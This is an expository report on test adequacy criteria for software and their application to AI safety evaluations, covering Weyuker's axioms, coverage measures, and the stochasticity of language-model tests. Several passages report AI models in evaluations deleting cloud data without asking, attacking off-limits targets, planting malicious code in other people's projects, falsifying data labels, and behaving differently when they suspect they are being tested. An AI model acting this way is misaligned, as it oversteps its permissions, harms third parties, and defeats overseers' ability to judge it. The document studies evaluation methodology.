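# What properties an adequacy criterion for AI safety evaluations should satisfy

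## What a test adequacy criterion is

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a system has been tested enough. Software engineers have argued over these rules since the mid-1970s, when John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart called "what is a test criterion?" the central question of software testing. Developers of large language models now face the same question about safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in September 2026, describes one such test. Before the release, OpenAI had the model redo the last step of 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, a level that includes deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the previous model.

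A developer with those results and thousands of other safety tests still has to decide whether that is enough testing. The number of tests alone can't settle this, since 54,218 coding tasks presumably contain very little about how the model talks to a teenager with an eating disorder. For ordinary software, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of research, observed that testing commonly stopped when money or time ran out. An adequacy criterion instead sets a condition that the tests must meet before testing stops.

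### The formal definition

Zhu and colleagues define a test adequacy criterion in terms of a program, a specification and a test set. The program *p* is the system under test, here an AI model. The specification *s* describes what the system should and should not do. The test set *t* contains the inputs or scenarios on which testers run the system. A test set is any subset of *D*, the set of all possible inputs, and *T* is the class of all such subsets.

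In its first version an adequacy criterion is a stopping rule, a function

C: P × S × T → {true, false},

where P and S are the sets of programs and specifications. If C(p, s, t) = true, the test set is adequate for that program and that specification, and testing can stop. Elaine Weyuker, who in 1986 proposed a list of axioms that any such rule should satisfy, thought this one of its most important uses.

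The second version is an adequacy measurement, a function

M: P × S × T → [0, 1],

which gives a degree of adequacy, with higher numbers for more thorough testing. A threshold turns a measurement into a stopping rule. Pick a number r, and let M_r(p, s, t) be true exactly when M(p, s, t) ≥ r. Going the other way is trivial, because a stopping rule is a measurement that only ever takes the values 0 and 1.

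For example, suppose the specification for a museum's ticket software has two requirements: children under six enter free, and everyone else pays $10. The code mistakenly gives free entry to six-year-olds too, so it has one branch for ages up to six and another for ages above six. Let M be the share of branches that the tests exercise. A test set with the ages 30 and 40 uses only the paying branch, so its degree of adequacy is 0.5. This is adequate if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 1. The formula for M doesn't determine the right threshold, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds.

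Adequacy also depends on all three ingredients. The ages 3 and 30 exercise both branches of the ticket program, but if it gains a third for pensioners, the same ages cover only two of the three branches. For the same reason, a published collection of safety prompts may be adequate for one model under one specification and fall well short for another.

### Adequacy and passing

"The tests were adequate" and "the system passed" are different statements, and the ticket program can supply each without the other. Test it with the ages 30 and 40: both visitors pay $10, as they should, so the program passes, but half of its code has never run. Now test it with the ages 6 and 30. Both branches run, so the tests are adequate by branch coverage, and the program fails, because the six-year-old gets in free. (There is a nastier case. The ages 3 and 30 exercise both branches and the program passes, with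 its fault still in place. Adequate testing plus a clean result does not add up to a correct program, at least for this criterion.)

Zhu and colleagues make the general point that somebody must still check the outputs against the specification, but measuring adequacy does not depend on the result. The person or program that does the checking is called the oracle. With language models, the oracle is a large problem, but it is separate from measuring adequacy.

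A language model can easily pass a safety evaluation without being adequately tested, because the same prompt can produce different answers each time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an experiment that gave each model each prompt three times, at the setting that makes the model's choice of words least random. Every model scored well, and for several of them a large majority of prompts produced no failures. Yet in earlier calibration runs on one model, Gemma-3N-E4B-it, the researchers had found that failures persisted at measurable rates even under cautious settings. If a model fails on a prompt one time in ten, three independent tries will produce no failure 73% of the time.

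### Where the requirements come from

Most criteria measure coverage, which is the share of elements on a given list that a test set exercises. These criteria differ in where the list comes from.

A specification-based criterion derives what must be tested from the specification. The simplest is requirement coverage, which calls for at least one test of every requirement. For the ticket program, that means testing one child under six and one other visitor. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to the safety claims that developers publish about their models. The researchers identified 56 claims, judged that prompts could test 29 of them, and found that existing benchmark prompts exercised 17. The degree of adequacy is 17 out of 29, about 0.59, if only the testable claims count, and 17 out of 56, about 0.30, if all of them do. Both are legitimate measurements,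 but a developer who reports only the first leaves out 27 claims. The study also shows that adequacy doesn't depend on whether the model passes. The researchers looked for cases in which a model refused a prompt but complied with an altered version of it, and human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these apparent failures, or 6.1%. If the reviewers had confirmed all of them, coverage would still be 17 out of 29.

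A program-based criterion takes its list from how the system is built, and branch coverage is the standard example. It can give a different result from requirement coverage on the same tests. The ages 6 and 30 exercise both branches of the faulty ticket program, but under the specification both visitors belong to "everyone else", so they cover only one of the two requirements. Almost every prompt to a language model runs through the same sequence of arithmetic, so there are no useful branches to count, and researchers have looked for substitutes. *RACC* (2026) proposes "representation-aware" coverage, which uses a sample of harmful prompts to find patterns inside the model that correspond to safety concepts, then scores a test set by how it activates those patterns. The paper describes the rigorous evaluation of safety test suites as largely overlooked.

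A usage-based criterion draws tests from expected use. The museum could pick 200 visitors at random from last year's records and test their ages. This sample is likely to reveal faults that affect many people, and its failure rate is an estimate of the failure rate in service. But it can miss faults that affect few people. If one visitor in a hundred is exactly six, 200 random draws will miss the fault about 13% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found few explicit criteria of this kind, though the idea underlies random testing in general.

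OpenAI's 54,218 tasks are a usage-based test set, but OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently. Even a perfect sample of tasks might not be enough if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

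### What AI safety evaluations test

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems, and their effects on society, to inform decisions about their use. It describes safety "evals" as a distinct tradition, concerned more with worst cases than with averages. The best-known method in this tradition is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into doing harm.

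Some of these evaluations test capability, such as whether the model can write working attack code or help someone make a weapon. Others test inclination, often called "propensity", which is what the model does when it could either do harm or refrain. Burden and colleagues count tests of dangerous capabilities as safety evaluations, whereas Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. This report uses the wider sense, which includes both kinds.

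One experiment in the Astra system card measured both capability and inclination. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI picked some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test machinery, which was off limits. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which is a measure of its capability. It never mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden location, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. This second result reflects Astra's inclination. Inability is an unlikely explanation because OpenAI made the forbidden flag roughly as hard to reach as the benchmark's easier problems.

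The two sorts of test need different test sets, and there is some mathematics behind this. In the usual model of capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that inclinations do not work like that, because too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. They make the chance of success proportional to

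σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the inclination. The product is high only when θ lies in a band between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very timid model and a reckless one both choose badly, for opposite reasons. They found that estimates of inclination from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and that capability and inclination together predicted better than either did separately.

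An adequate test of what a model is inclined to do has to include both requests it should refuse and requests it should help with. If every prompt asks for harmful help, a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

Tests also differ in whether testers look inside the model. In a behavioural test, testers judge the results only by what the model outputs or does. An internals-based test uses the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an input) to choose inputs, judge results, or both. Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, still counts as behavioural because that text is output. OpenAI's monitor read the chain of thought on the 54,218 tasks.

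*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internals-based example, Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model privately believed it was being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked this belief to a specific choice the model made. 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A purely behavioural test would miss any such belief that the model did not state. But cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

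### When a clean result justifies a release

When a developer tests a model in order to repair it, every failure is useful, and a thin test set just means that the developer finds fewer faults. One confirmed failure shows that the model departs from its specification, however poor the test set was, but finding no failures is weak evidence if the tests are weak. Test adequacy therefore matters most for release decisions, which rely on the absence of failures. Anthropic, which says that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, similarly says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

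Developers now build such claims into explicit arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) infers from the company's alignment assessment that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) is unlikely. The test results are a premise of this inference, so it is weak if the tests were inadequate, even if every result is accurate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers from the evaluation group METR, examined the section containing this inference in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called the section "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

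Events had already given some reason to doubt the argument. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that the same model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. This was not ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and it was running without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident partly to two tendencies that earlier system cards had described, so testing had not missed them altogether. Still, Anthropic cited the incidents in its next system card when it raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

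In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that the zero on the planted-flag test covers only two planted services during unusually hard problems, and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The card also reports a related test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for instance by slipping malicious code into other people's software projects. When the instructions included an explicit restriction, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced it, so the 12% rate is an unreliable guide to real-world conduct. But a developer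 who ran only the planted-flag test would have seen a perfect score and not known about these attacks.

Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given that awareness and the short testing period.

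## The axioms proposed for software tests and the dispute over them

Criteria can disagree about the same tests, as branch coverage and requirement coverage do for the ticket program, so anyone choosing between criteria needs a way to judge them. One way is to measure how many faults each criterion finds. Another is to list the properties that any sensible criterion must have and check each criterion against them. Weyuker (1986) used the second approach in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*. She called her properties axioms, showed that they are consistent with one another, and found that only two of the five existing criteria she checked satisfied all of them.

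### The axioms of 1986

Weyuker wrote the axioms for stopping rules and had in mind program-based criteria, which are based on the code. In the table, P and Q are programs and T is a test set. The reasons mostly follow Memon's lecture slides, *Properties of Criteria*.

| Axiom | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has an adequate test set. | Otherwise nobody could ever finish testing some programs. |
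| Non-exhaustive applicability | Some program has an adequate test set that leaves out at least one possible input. | A criterion that always requires every input is useless in practice. |
| Monotonicity | If T is adequate for P, and T′ contains every test in T, then T′ is adequate for P. | Extra tests cannot undo testing already done. |
| Inadequate empty set | The empty set is not adequate for any program. | Running no tests is not testing. |
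| Antiextensionality | There are programs P and Q that give the same output for every input, and a T that is adequate for P but not for Q. | Tests should reflect how a program works as well as what it computes. |
| General multiple change | There are programs P and Q of the same shape, and a T that is adequate for P but not for Q. | Similar-looking code can need different tests. |
| Antidecomposition | There is a program P with a component Q, and a T that is adequate for P, such that the values reaching Q when P runs on T are not adequate for Q. | Testing a part in one context does not test it for every context. |
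| Anticomposition | There are programs P and Q, and a T that is adequate for P, such that the values P passes on to Q are adequate for Q, but T is not adequate for P followed by Q. | Parts can interact. |

Weyuker assumed that a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so the test set in the applicability axiom is finite. It also follows that an exhaustive test set, one containing every input, is always adequate, because it contains some adequate set and, by monotonicity, adding tests to an adequate set keeps it adequate.

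Memon mentions a plausible rule that violates monotonicity: stop when testing finds fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 hours. If the first 1,000 hours turn up 40 errors, the testing is adequate. If the next 1,000 hours turn up 80, the combined rate rises to 60 per 1,000 hours and the testing is no longer adequate.

The ticket program can illustrate most of the axioms about code. If a programmer adds a branch for pensioners that charges them the same $10 as other adults, no visitor pays a different price, but the ages 3 and 30 no longer exercise every branch. Branch coverage therefore satisfies antiextensionality. General multiple change concerns programs with the same shape, meaning that one can be turned into the other by swapping comparison signs, constants or arithmetic operators. The faulty program gives free entry when the age is at most 6. Changing the 6 to 60 keeps the shape, but a three-year-old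 and a 30-year-old then both get in free, and the paying branch never runs.

Memon's example for antidecomposition is a program that reads two numbers and passes them to a general sorting routine. A few pairs may be enough to test the program, but they don't test how the routine handles a list of three, which matters once someone reuses the routine elsewhere.

Anticomposition requires that tests that are adequate for each part of a program sometimes count as inadequate for the whole. Suppose the museum adds a second step that takes $2 off for members. Two tests, one with a four-year-old non-member and one with a 30-year-old member, exercise both branches of the pricing step and both branches of the discount step. They produce the correct prices, $0 and $8. But neither test covers a four-year-old member, who would be charged minus $2.

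### Gödel adequacy and the additions of 1988

The eight axioms allow a ridiculous criterion. A program is a piece of text, and standard methods named after the logician Kurt Gödel can encode any text as a single whole number from which a computer can recover it. Memon's slides define a test set as "Gödel adequate" for a program if it contains that program's number. If the ticket program's number were 48,213, a single test with the visitor's age set to 48,213 would be adequate.

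This criterion does not depend on what the program does, how it is written or what it is for, yet it satisfies all eight axioms. Every program has an adequate test set of size one, adding tests never removes the magic number, and the empty set does not contain it. The other axioms only require that different programs sometimes need different tests, which they do because their numbers differ.

Weyuker's 1988 article, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria*, described the earlier axioms as a "preliminary set". Zhu and colleagues list the three that she added to rule out unsuitable criteria:

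- Renaming: if P and Q differ only in the names of their variables, a test set is adequate for P exactly when it is adequate for Q.
- Complexity: for every number n, some program has an adequate test set of size n but none of size n − 1.
- Statement coverage: every adequate test set executes every statement of the program that some input can reach.

The renaming axiom rules out Gödel adequacy, because changing a program's variable names changes its Gödel number. Memon's slides then define a version that replaces the variable names with standard ones, x₁, x₂ and so on, before computing the number. This version satisfies the renaming axiom but is just as silly. It does fail the complexity axiom, because one test is always enough, and it also fails statement coverage.

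The statement coverage axiom requires every criterion to be at least as strict as statement coverage, which also rules out some sensible criteria. In the ticket program, the ages 3 and 6 cover both requirements in the specification, which says the six-year-old should pay. But both visitors go through the free branch, so the paying branch never runs, and requirement coverage violates the axiom. It would also violate antiextensionality and general multiple change, because it does not depend on the code. These axioms were meant for program-based criteria, so the violations do not count against Weyuker. But the violations matter for applying her list to AI safety evaluations, many of which start from a list of risks or rules.

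### Familiar criteria against the list

The next table applies the definitions to four criteria. Path coverage requires a test of every route through the program from start to finish, so it is stricter than branch coverage. In the program with the members' discount, two tests can cover all four branches, but covering all four paths takes four tests.

| Axiom | Statement coverage | Statement coverage, reachable code only | Path coverage, executable paths only | Gödel adequacy |
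|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inadequate empty set | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Antiextensionality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| General multiple change | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Antidecomposition | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Anticomposition | no | no | yes | yes |
| Renaming | yes | yes | yes | no |
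| Complexity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Statement coverage | yes | yes | yes | no |

Branch coverage satisfies the same axioms as statement coverage, provided that a program without branches still needs one test. Mutation adequacy, which measures whether tests can detect planted faults, fails applicability and monotonicity in its original form because it also required the program to pass its tests. Weyuker suggested dropping this requirement.

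Statement coverage fails applicability because some programs contain unreachable code. Suppose the ticket program first checks whether the visitor is 6 or under and, if so, lets them in free. If not, it checks whether they are 4 or under and, if so, prints a toddler badge. Otherwise it charges $10. Nobody can get a badge, because everyone aged 4 or under has already been let in free. Statement coverage requires a test that executes the badge line, so no set of tests is adequate, even one that tries every possible age.

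The obvious repair is to require tests to cover only the reachable statements. The program then has an adequate test set, but testers need to know which statements are reachable, and no general procedure can determine this for every program. A line placed after an arbitrary calculation is reachable exactly when the calculation finishes for some input, and deciding whether it does is a version of the halting problem. In the toddler badges example, a programmer can tell by reading the code. In a large program, a tester with one line still unexecuted may not know whether to keep looking for an input or give up.

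The same repair also changes whether statement coverage satisfies antidecomposition. Under ordinary statement coverage, an adequate test set runs every line of the program, including every line of each component, so the components are always adequately tested too. If unreachable lines don't count, a test set can be adequate for a program even when one of its components sits inside a block that never executes. The repaired criterion therefore satisfies the axiom, but it seems odd to count this in its favor.

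### Objections to the axioms

Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, doubted that the properties were fundamental and that Weyuker had stated them precisely enough. They tightened the definitions and reanalysed the testing strategies she had assessed, which tended to do better as a result. Weyuker rebutted their arguments in the same publication. Whether a strategy fails a property can depend heavily on the definitions used. For example, statement coverage has three failures in the first column of the table above and one in the second, though many programmers would call both versions "statement coverage".

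A second complaint was that Weyuker's axioms cannot distinguish most criteria. Zhu and colleagues report that Zweben and Gourlay, and also Richard Hamlet, questioned for this reason whether an axiomatic approach could provide useful comparisons. The table supports the complaint, since every criterion in it satisfies the same five of the eleven axioms, including a criterion that only requires entering a particular number.

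Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, found several dependencies among the eleven properties and traced them largely to five that are very weak, because each requires only that an example exist. For instance, requirement coverage ignores code completely, but it can be made to satisfy antiextensionality by adding one arbitrary rule that the tests for one particular program must also include the number 17. Other programs with the same behaviour don't need the 17, so the property holds, even though the criterion still ignores the code of every other program.

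The non-exhaustive applicability axiom follows from three others: applicability, monotonicity and antiextensionality. Applicability and monotonicity together make the exhaustive test set adequate for every program. By antiextensionality, some test set T is adequate for a program P but inadequate for a program Q that accepts the same inputs. T can't be exhaustive, or it would be adequate for Q. So P has an adequate test set that isn't exhaustive, which is what non-exhaustive applicability requires.

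Parrish and Zweben reduced the eleven properties to seven, each mathematically strong, by strengthening three of them. They also made explicit the role of the specification, which Weyuker had left implicit, so that the properties could apply to criteria that don't use the program's structure. This is probably their most useful contribution for AI evaluations, where a tester may have a detailed specification but no access to the model's weights.

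Bringing in specifications created new problems. In *Clarifying some fundamental concepts in software testing*, Parrish and Zweben (1993) proposed further properties for certain realistic models of testing and adjusted the definitions of some popular criteria to fit. They formally counted a test set as inadequate if it contained an input outside the permitted domain. Zhu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with monotonicity, because adding a visitor aged −4 to an adequate set of ages makes the set inadequate. Ignoring such inputs when measuring adequacy avoids the conflict. Parrish and Zweben also tried to accommodate the correctness condition, under which a test set is adequate only if the program passes every test. To do this, they restricted monotonicity to test sets that the program passes. Weyuker held that passing has no role in deciding adequacy.

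Zhu (1995), in *Axiomatic assessment of control flow-based software test adequacy criteria*, identified another weakness, the reliance on negative properties. Antidecomposition and anticomposition specify what does not follow from adequate testing, but little about what it requires. Zhu combined Weyuker's framework with five positive requirements that Baker and colleagues had proposed in 1986, modifying them because some conflicted with Weyuker's axioms. The combined list could distinguish between subtly different criteria, and it favoured one called cycle combination. This partly answers Hamlet's complaint, since it shows that an axiomatic comparison can produce a ranking. But the ranking is meaningful only if the positive requirements are connected with finding faults, which axiomatic analysis cannot establish.

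Zhu and colleagues still defend the axiomatic approach. They argue that it forces people to make a vague concept exact, isolates structures that recur in different settings, lets people explore systematically what their assumptions imply, and shows what can be expressed in a given form. The last point makes Hamlet's objection a research question, because if yes-or-no properties can't tell criteria apart, the yes-or-no form may be at fault.

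### Axioms for degrees of adequacy

Zhu and Hall (1993), in *Test data adequacy measurement*, wrote axioms for adequacy measurements instead of stopping rules. Fix a program and a specification, and write M(t) for the degree of adequacy of a test set t, with D again the set of all inputs. Their five axioms are:

1. Inadequacy of the empty set: M(∅) = 0.
2. Adequacy of exhaustive testing: M(D) = 1.
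3. Monotonicity: if t₁ ⊆ t₂, then M(t₁) ≤ M(t₂).
4. Convergence: if t₁ ⊆ t₂ ⊆ t₃ ⊆ …, then the limit of M(tₙ) as n grows is M(t₁ ∪ t₂ ∪ t₃ ∪ …).
5. Diminishing returns: if c ⊆ d, then M(t ∪ c) − M(c) ≥ M(t ∪ d) − M(d).

This system has a separate axiom that an exhaustive test set must score 1, whereas in Weyuker's system the adequacy of exhaustive testing follows from applicability and monotonicity. A score that counts unreachable code breaks the axiom, because even the exhaustive set scores below 1. Scoring safety prompts against all 56 of the published claims mentioned earlier also breaks it, since a test set containing every possible prompt would score only about 0.52. Excluding whatever no test can reach fixes both scores. This is safe for unreachable code, which never runs, but a safety claim that no prompt can test may still be false, so a developer should report which claims were excluded.

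Convergence rules out scores that leap at infinity. Suppose a program contains a loop that can run any number of times, so it has infinitely many paths. A finite test set covers finitely many of them, which is 0% of the total. Keep adding tests and the score stays at 0 forever, yet the set of all inputs covers every path and scores 1. Path coverage therefore fails the axiom. (It got a "yes" for applicability in the table above only because Weyuker assumed finitely many inputs.)

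If a criterion satisfies both convergence and the adequacy of exhaustive testing, some finite test set comes arbitrarily close to full adequacy. Zhu and Hall call this finite applicability. All the inputs can be listed in order if they are finite strings of characters. Let tₙ be the first n of them. Together these sets make up D, the set of all inputs, which scores 1, so the scores M(tₙ) must approach 1. Some finite n is therefore enough to reach any target below 1, such as 0.99, but the proof gives no upper limit on n, which could be astronomically large.

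Diminishing returns means that adding a batch of tests raises the score of a small test set at least as much as it raises the score of a larger set containing the small one. In the two-branch ticket program, a 30-year-old visitor raises branch coverage by 0.5 if no tests have run, and by nothing if a 40-year-old has already been tested. A combined test set therefore can't score more than the sum of its parts' scores. If one team's tests score 0.4 and another team's score 0.3, the combined set scores at most 0.7.

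This axiom can conflict with a reasonable adequacy criterion. To stop a model from scoring well by refusing everything, a tester might give a test set credit for a topic only when it contains both a harmful request and a similar harmless one. The harmful request then adds nothing on its own but raises the test set's score when the harmless one is already there, so returns increase. The conflict goes away if each pair counts as a single test, but nothing in the axiom indicates that tests should be counted that way.

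### Why scores from different criteria don't convert

Zhu and Hall's approach borrows from measurement theory, which studies when numbers faithfully represent something in the world. A formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, so the warmer of two days has the higher temperature on both scales. By contrast, Zhu, Hall and other colleagues proved in their irregularity theorem that some adequacy measurements that satisfy the axioms cannot be transformed into each other. According to Zhu and colleagues, few existing criteria can be converted from one to another.

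The original ticket program is enough to see the problem:

| Ages tested | Branch coverage | Requirement coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Two consecutive rows have a branch score of 1 but requirement scores of 1 and 0.5, so no formula can convert branch scores into requirement scores. The criteria disagree more in the last two rows, where they rank the test sets in opposite orders. Both of those sets include the six-year-old and find the fault, while the set with perfect scores misses it.

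So "90% coverage" means little until a developer says what it is 90% of. If one lab reports 0.9 on a list of risk categories and another reports 0.7 on patterns of activity inside its model, we can't conclude that the first lab tested more thoroughly. Averaging the two kinds of score into an overall adequacy figure doesn't help, because the result depends on a weighting that nobody has justified. Zhu and colleagues treat the various criteria as approximations to an ideal measure of adequacy, and want to find the error in each. This assumes that there is one ideal measure. Zhu and Hall's theory does assume that any two tests can be ranked, but the last two rows of the table give some reason to doubt it, because each set tests something that the other leaves out and it isn't clear that either is more thorough overall.

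### Defects the axioms have exposed

The best argument for the axioms is the effect that one of them, applicability, had on data-flow testing. Data-flow criteria follow values through a program. If the program stores a price in one place and uses it in another, the tests should include a run in which the stored price reaches that use. Weyuker helped invent these criteria, in work with Sandra Rapps published in 1985, but they failed her own axiom. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) illustrates the problem with a loop that always runs exactly five times. A diagram of the program contains routes that go round the loop twice, nine times or not at all, but no input can make the program take them. Frankl and Weyuker had found with their own testing tool that, for many programs, no test set could satisfy a given data-flow criterion.

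Frankl and Weyuker redefined the criteria to require only the connections that some run can exercise. Every program then has an adequate test set, which wasn't true under the old criteria, where no algorithm could always decide whether one existed. However, no algorithm can always decide whether a given test set meets the new criteria. The change also affected how the criteria rank by strictness. One of the old data-flow criteria guaranteed branch coverage, but its new version does so only for programs that never use a variable before giving it a value. Frankl and Weyuker found this discouraging, since they had hoped for criteria between branch coverage and path coverage in strictness. They suggested that testers look for such variables separately and, where they find any, check branch coverage directly.

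Neural Coverage (NLC), a coverage criterion for neural networks, violates monotonicity. Yuan and colleagues introduced it in 2023, along with eight requirements for such criteria. NLC met all eight, but monotonicity was not among them. NLC scores a test set by how widely the outputs of the network's neurons vary, singly and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, consider one neuron and two tests that produce the outputs +10 and −10. The variance, and hence the score, is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5, although the larger set still contains both original tests.

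Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the score could fall, and proposed ignoring any test that lowers it. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the ±10 tests run first, the method ignores the ±5 tests and the final score is 100, but if the ±5 tests run first, all four count and the score is 62.5. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still be useful for guiding programs that generate new tests.

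NLC satisfied every property on its designers' list, and Gödel adequacy satisfied Weyuker's first eight axioms, but each lacked a property that the list left out. Even satisfying a longer list doesn't guarantee that a criterion finds faults. Path coverage restricted to executable paths satisfies all eleven of Weyuker's axioms, as the table of criteria shows. The original ticket program has two paths, and the ages 3 and 30 exercise both. The program passes both tests, so the testing counts as adequate, even though the program still wrongly lets a six-year-old in free.

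## What is tested, against what, and who judges when the program is a language model

The letters in C(p, s, t) are easy to identify for the ticket program. The program is a page of code, the specification is two sentences long, and a test is an age, which always produces the same price. They are harder to identify for a language model, because its behaviour depends on how someone sets it up and its specification may be a long document that careful readers interpret differently. Checking the model's answers is also much harder than checking a price, and the definition doesn't include whoever does the checking.

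### The program is the whole configured system

A model's weights do nothing by themselves. People run them with a system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer), sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks words, and often tools and a memory of earlier sessions. Changing any of these can change the behaviour, so they all belong in p.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. In their invented example, the questionnaire tells the model that it works inside an AI company that will retire its weights tomorrow, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself if it could. An agent in that position would have to work out its situation from messages such as lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about an upgrade,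 and nobody would offer it a yes-or-no choice. It would also act over many steps, while surrounding software prompted it to plan.

The two researchers cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when the same weights ran as an agent. They call the evidence preliminary, but it is enough to rule out treating the bare model and the agent as one program, and someone has to check whether results carry over between them. The same applies to a model with and without stored memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares responses to each request with an empty memory and with stored memories. In the notation above, those are two programs with the same weights.

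### A test is a repeated trial

The formal definition treats a test set as a set of inputs, which can't contain the same input twice. A tester who runs a prompt once and a tester who runs it a hundred times therefore have the same test set, and any criterion must give them the same score. This is fine for the ticket program, where entering the same age again reveals nothing new, but a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the second tester knows far more about its behavior.

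Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's responses to the same harmful request receive different safety verdicts. He gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting for randomness). A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different verdicts across the 20 runs. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single response matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time.

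Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, the verdict changed between seeds for 5–12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the judge, which accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 changes. Instability was worst where the rules are unclear. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a verdict. On Llama, this was true of 89% of requests for copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

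Larger models vary too. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* reran prompts that had apparently got Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to comply with a harmful request, and only about 80% of the new responses counted as compliant. Responses also vary with the wording of a request, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) argues that testing one standard wording of each request hides this variation.

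A test should be a pair (x, n), where x is the input and n the number of independent runs, and a test set should be a set of such pairs. Testers also have to say how they turn n runs into a result. If an attack works with probability q on each try, the chance that at least one of K tries works is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, gives the example of q = 1% and K = 392, for which the chance is about 98%. One developer could report a failure rate of 1% and another 98% for the same model and attack, and both would be right. Choosing n large enough to find rare failures is a separate problem.

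### The specification is usually vague

The natural candidates for s are the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025) used those published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These documents leave a lot open to interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. So Claude flagged at least 630 responses that o3 did not.

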